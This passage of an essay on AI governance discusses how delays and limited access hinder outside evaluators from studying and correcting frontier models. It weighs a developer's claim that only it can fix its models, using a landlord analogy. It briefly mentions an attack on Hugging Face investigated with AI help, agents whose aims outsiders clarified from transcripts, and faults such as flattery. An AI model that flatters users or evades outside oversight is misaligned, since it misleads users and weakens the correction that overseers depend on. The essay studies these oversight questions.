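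A fixed delay matters more if progress speeds up. In one forecast that the post uses, the newest model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 times and 9 times. These are guesses based on an uncertain model of AI progress, and the author thinks they overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work. But the delay would still affect anyone investigating a frontier model, because an investigator whose AI reader is much weaker than the developer's would miss more. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol to read their transcripts.

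Events since then partly support both sides. OpenAI kept GPT‑6.1 Astra from the public, and it never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But it did release GPT‑6 Astra, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5. One commenter on the post doubted that companies could keep growing revenue without selling better models. The author replied that an end to wide releases was plausible but unlikely, with perhaps a 10% chance.

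Another commenter gave a reason to expect better access. As developers hire more people and their models become more dangerous, they will want systems that stay secure even if an employee is a spy. A fine-tuning service that is safe to offer an untrustworthy employee is also much safer to offer an outsider. The commenter also distinguished using a model to speed up one's work from studying the model itself, which requires fine-tuning and access to its internal activity.

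Correcting a model depends mainly on being able to study it, and the recent agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI make that easier for a few chosen evaluators. The gap could therefore narrow for them and widen for everyone else. A university researcher, for example, gains nothing directly from METR's laptops at Anthropic.

### "Only we can fix it"

A developer could argue that because nobody else can correct its models, it should do so itself and outsiders should only report faults. This argument has some force. A faulty model can keep causing harm until someone repairs it, and only the developer has all the tools for the repair and engineers who know from experience how the model responds to training. An outsider would take longer and might break something else. If the developer alone controls the model, everyone also knows whom to blame when a repair fails.

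This argument is convincing for a fault in a live model today, since no regulator could have restored the earlier GPT‑4o in 24 hours. It is a much weaker argument for leaving things as they are. If a landlord has the only key to the boiler room, the tenants should call him when the heating fails. But their inability to repair the boiler doesn't justify his keeping the only key, because that is why they can't repair it. He needs a separate reason, such as the risk of a gas explosion.

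Likewise, a developer can't justify withholding its checkpoints by pointing out that outsiders can't trace faults. It would need another reason, such as the danger of leaks. For most of the tools outsiders could use immediately, those reasons support conditions on access, such as working on site, rather than refusal. When OpenAI supplied nearly complete transcripts, three outsiders corrected its account of what its own agents had been trying to do.

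The argument is stronger for changing the model. Developers choose to keep their recipes secret, but publishing them wouldn't give AISI the chips or the experienced engineers. Restricting access can also be justified, even when it leaves others unable to change the model. The danger of theft is a strong reason not to send out copies of the weights, and two organisations changing the same live service independently would cause confusion.

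A developer may not want to make a repair even when no one else can. DeepSeek had little reason to remove R1's censorship, and a developer could lose business by correcting a fault that users like, such as flattery. A developer may also decide too quickly that its repair has worked. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies grade "their own homework" has a mixed record in many industries.

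The developer can make the repair while someone else decides whether it is good enough. This is roughly what happened with Fable 5. CAISI could judge Anthropic's repair because it had both the old and new safeguards to test.
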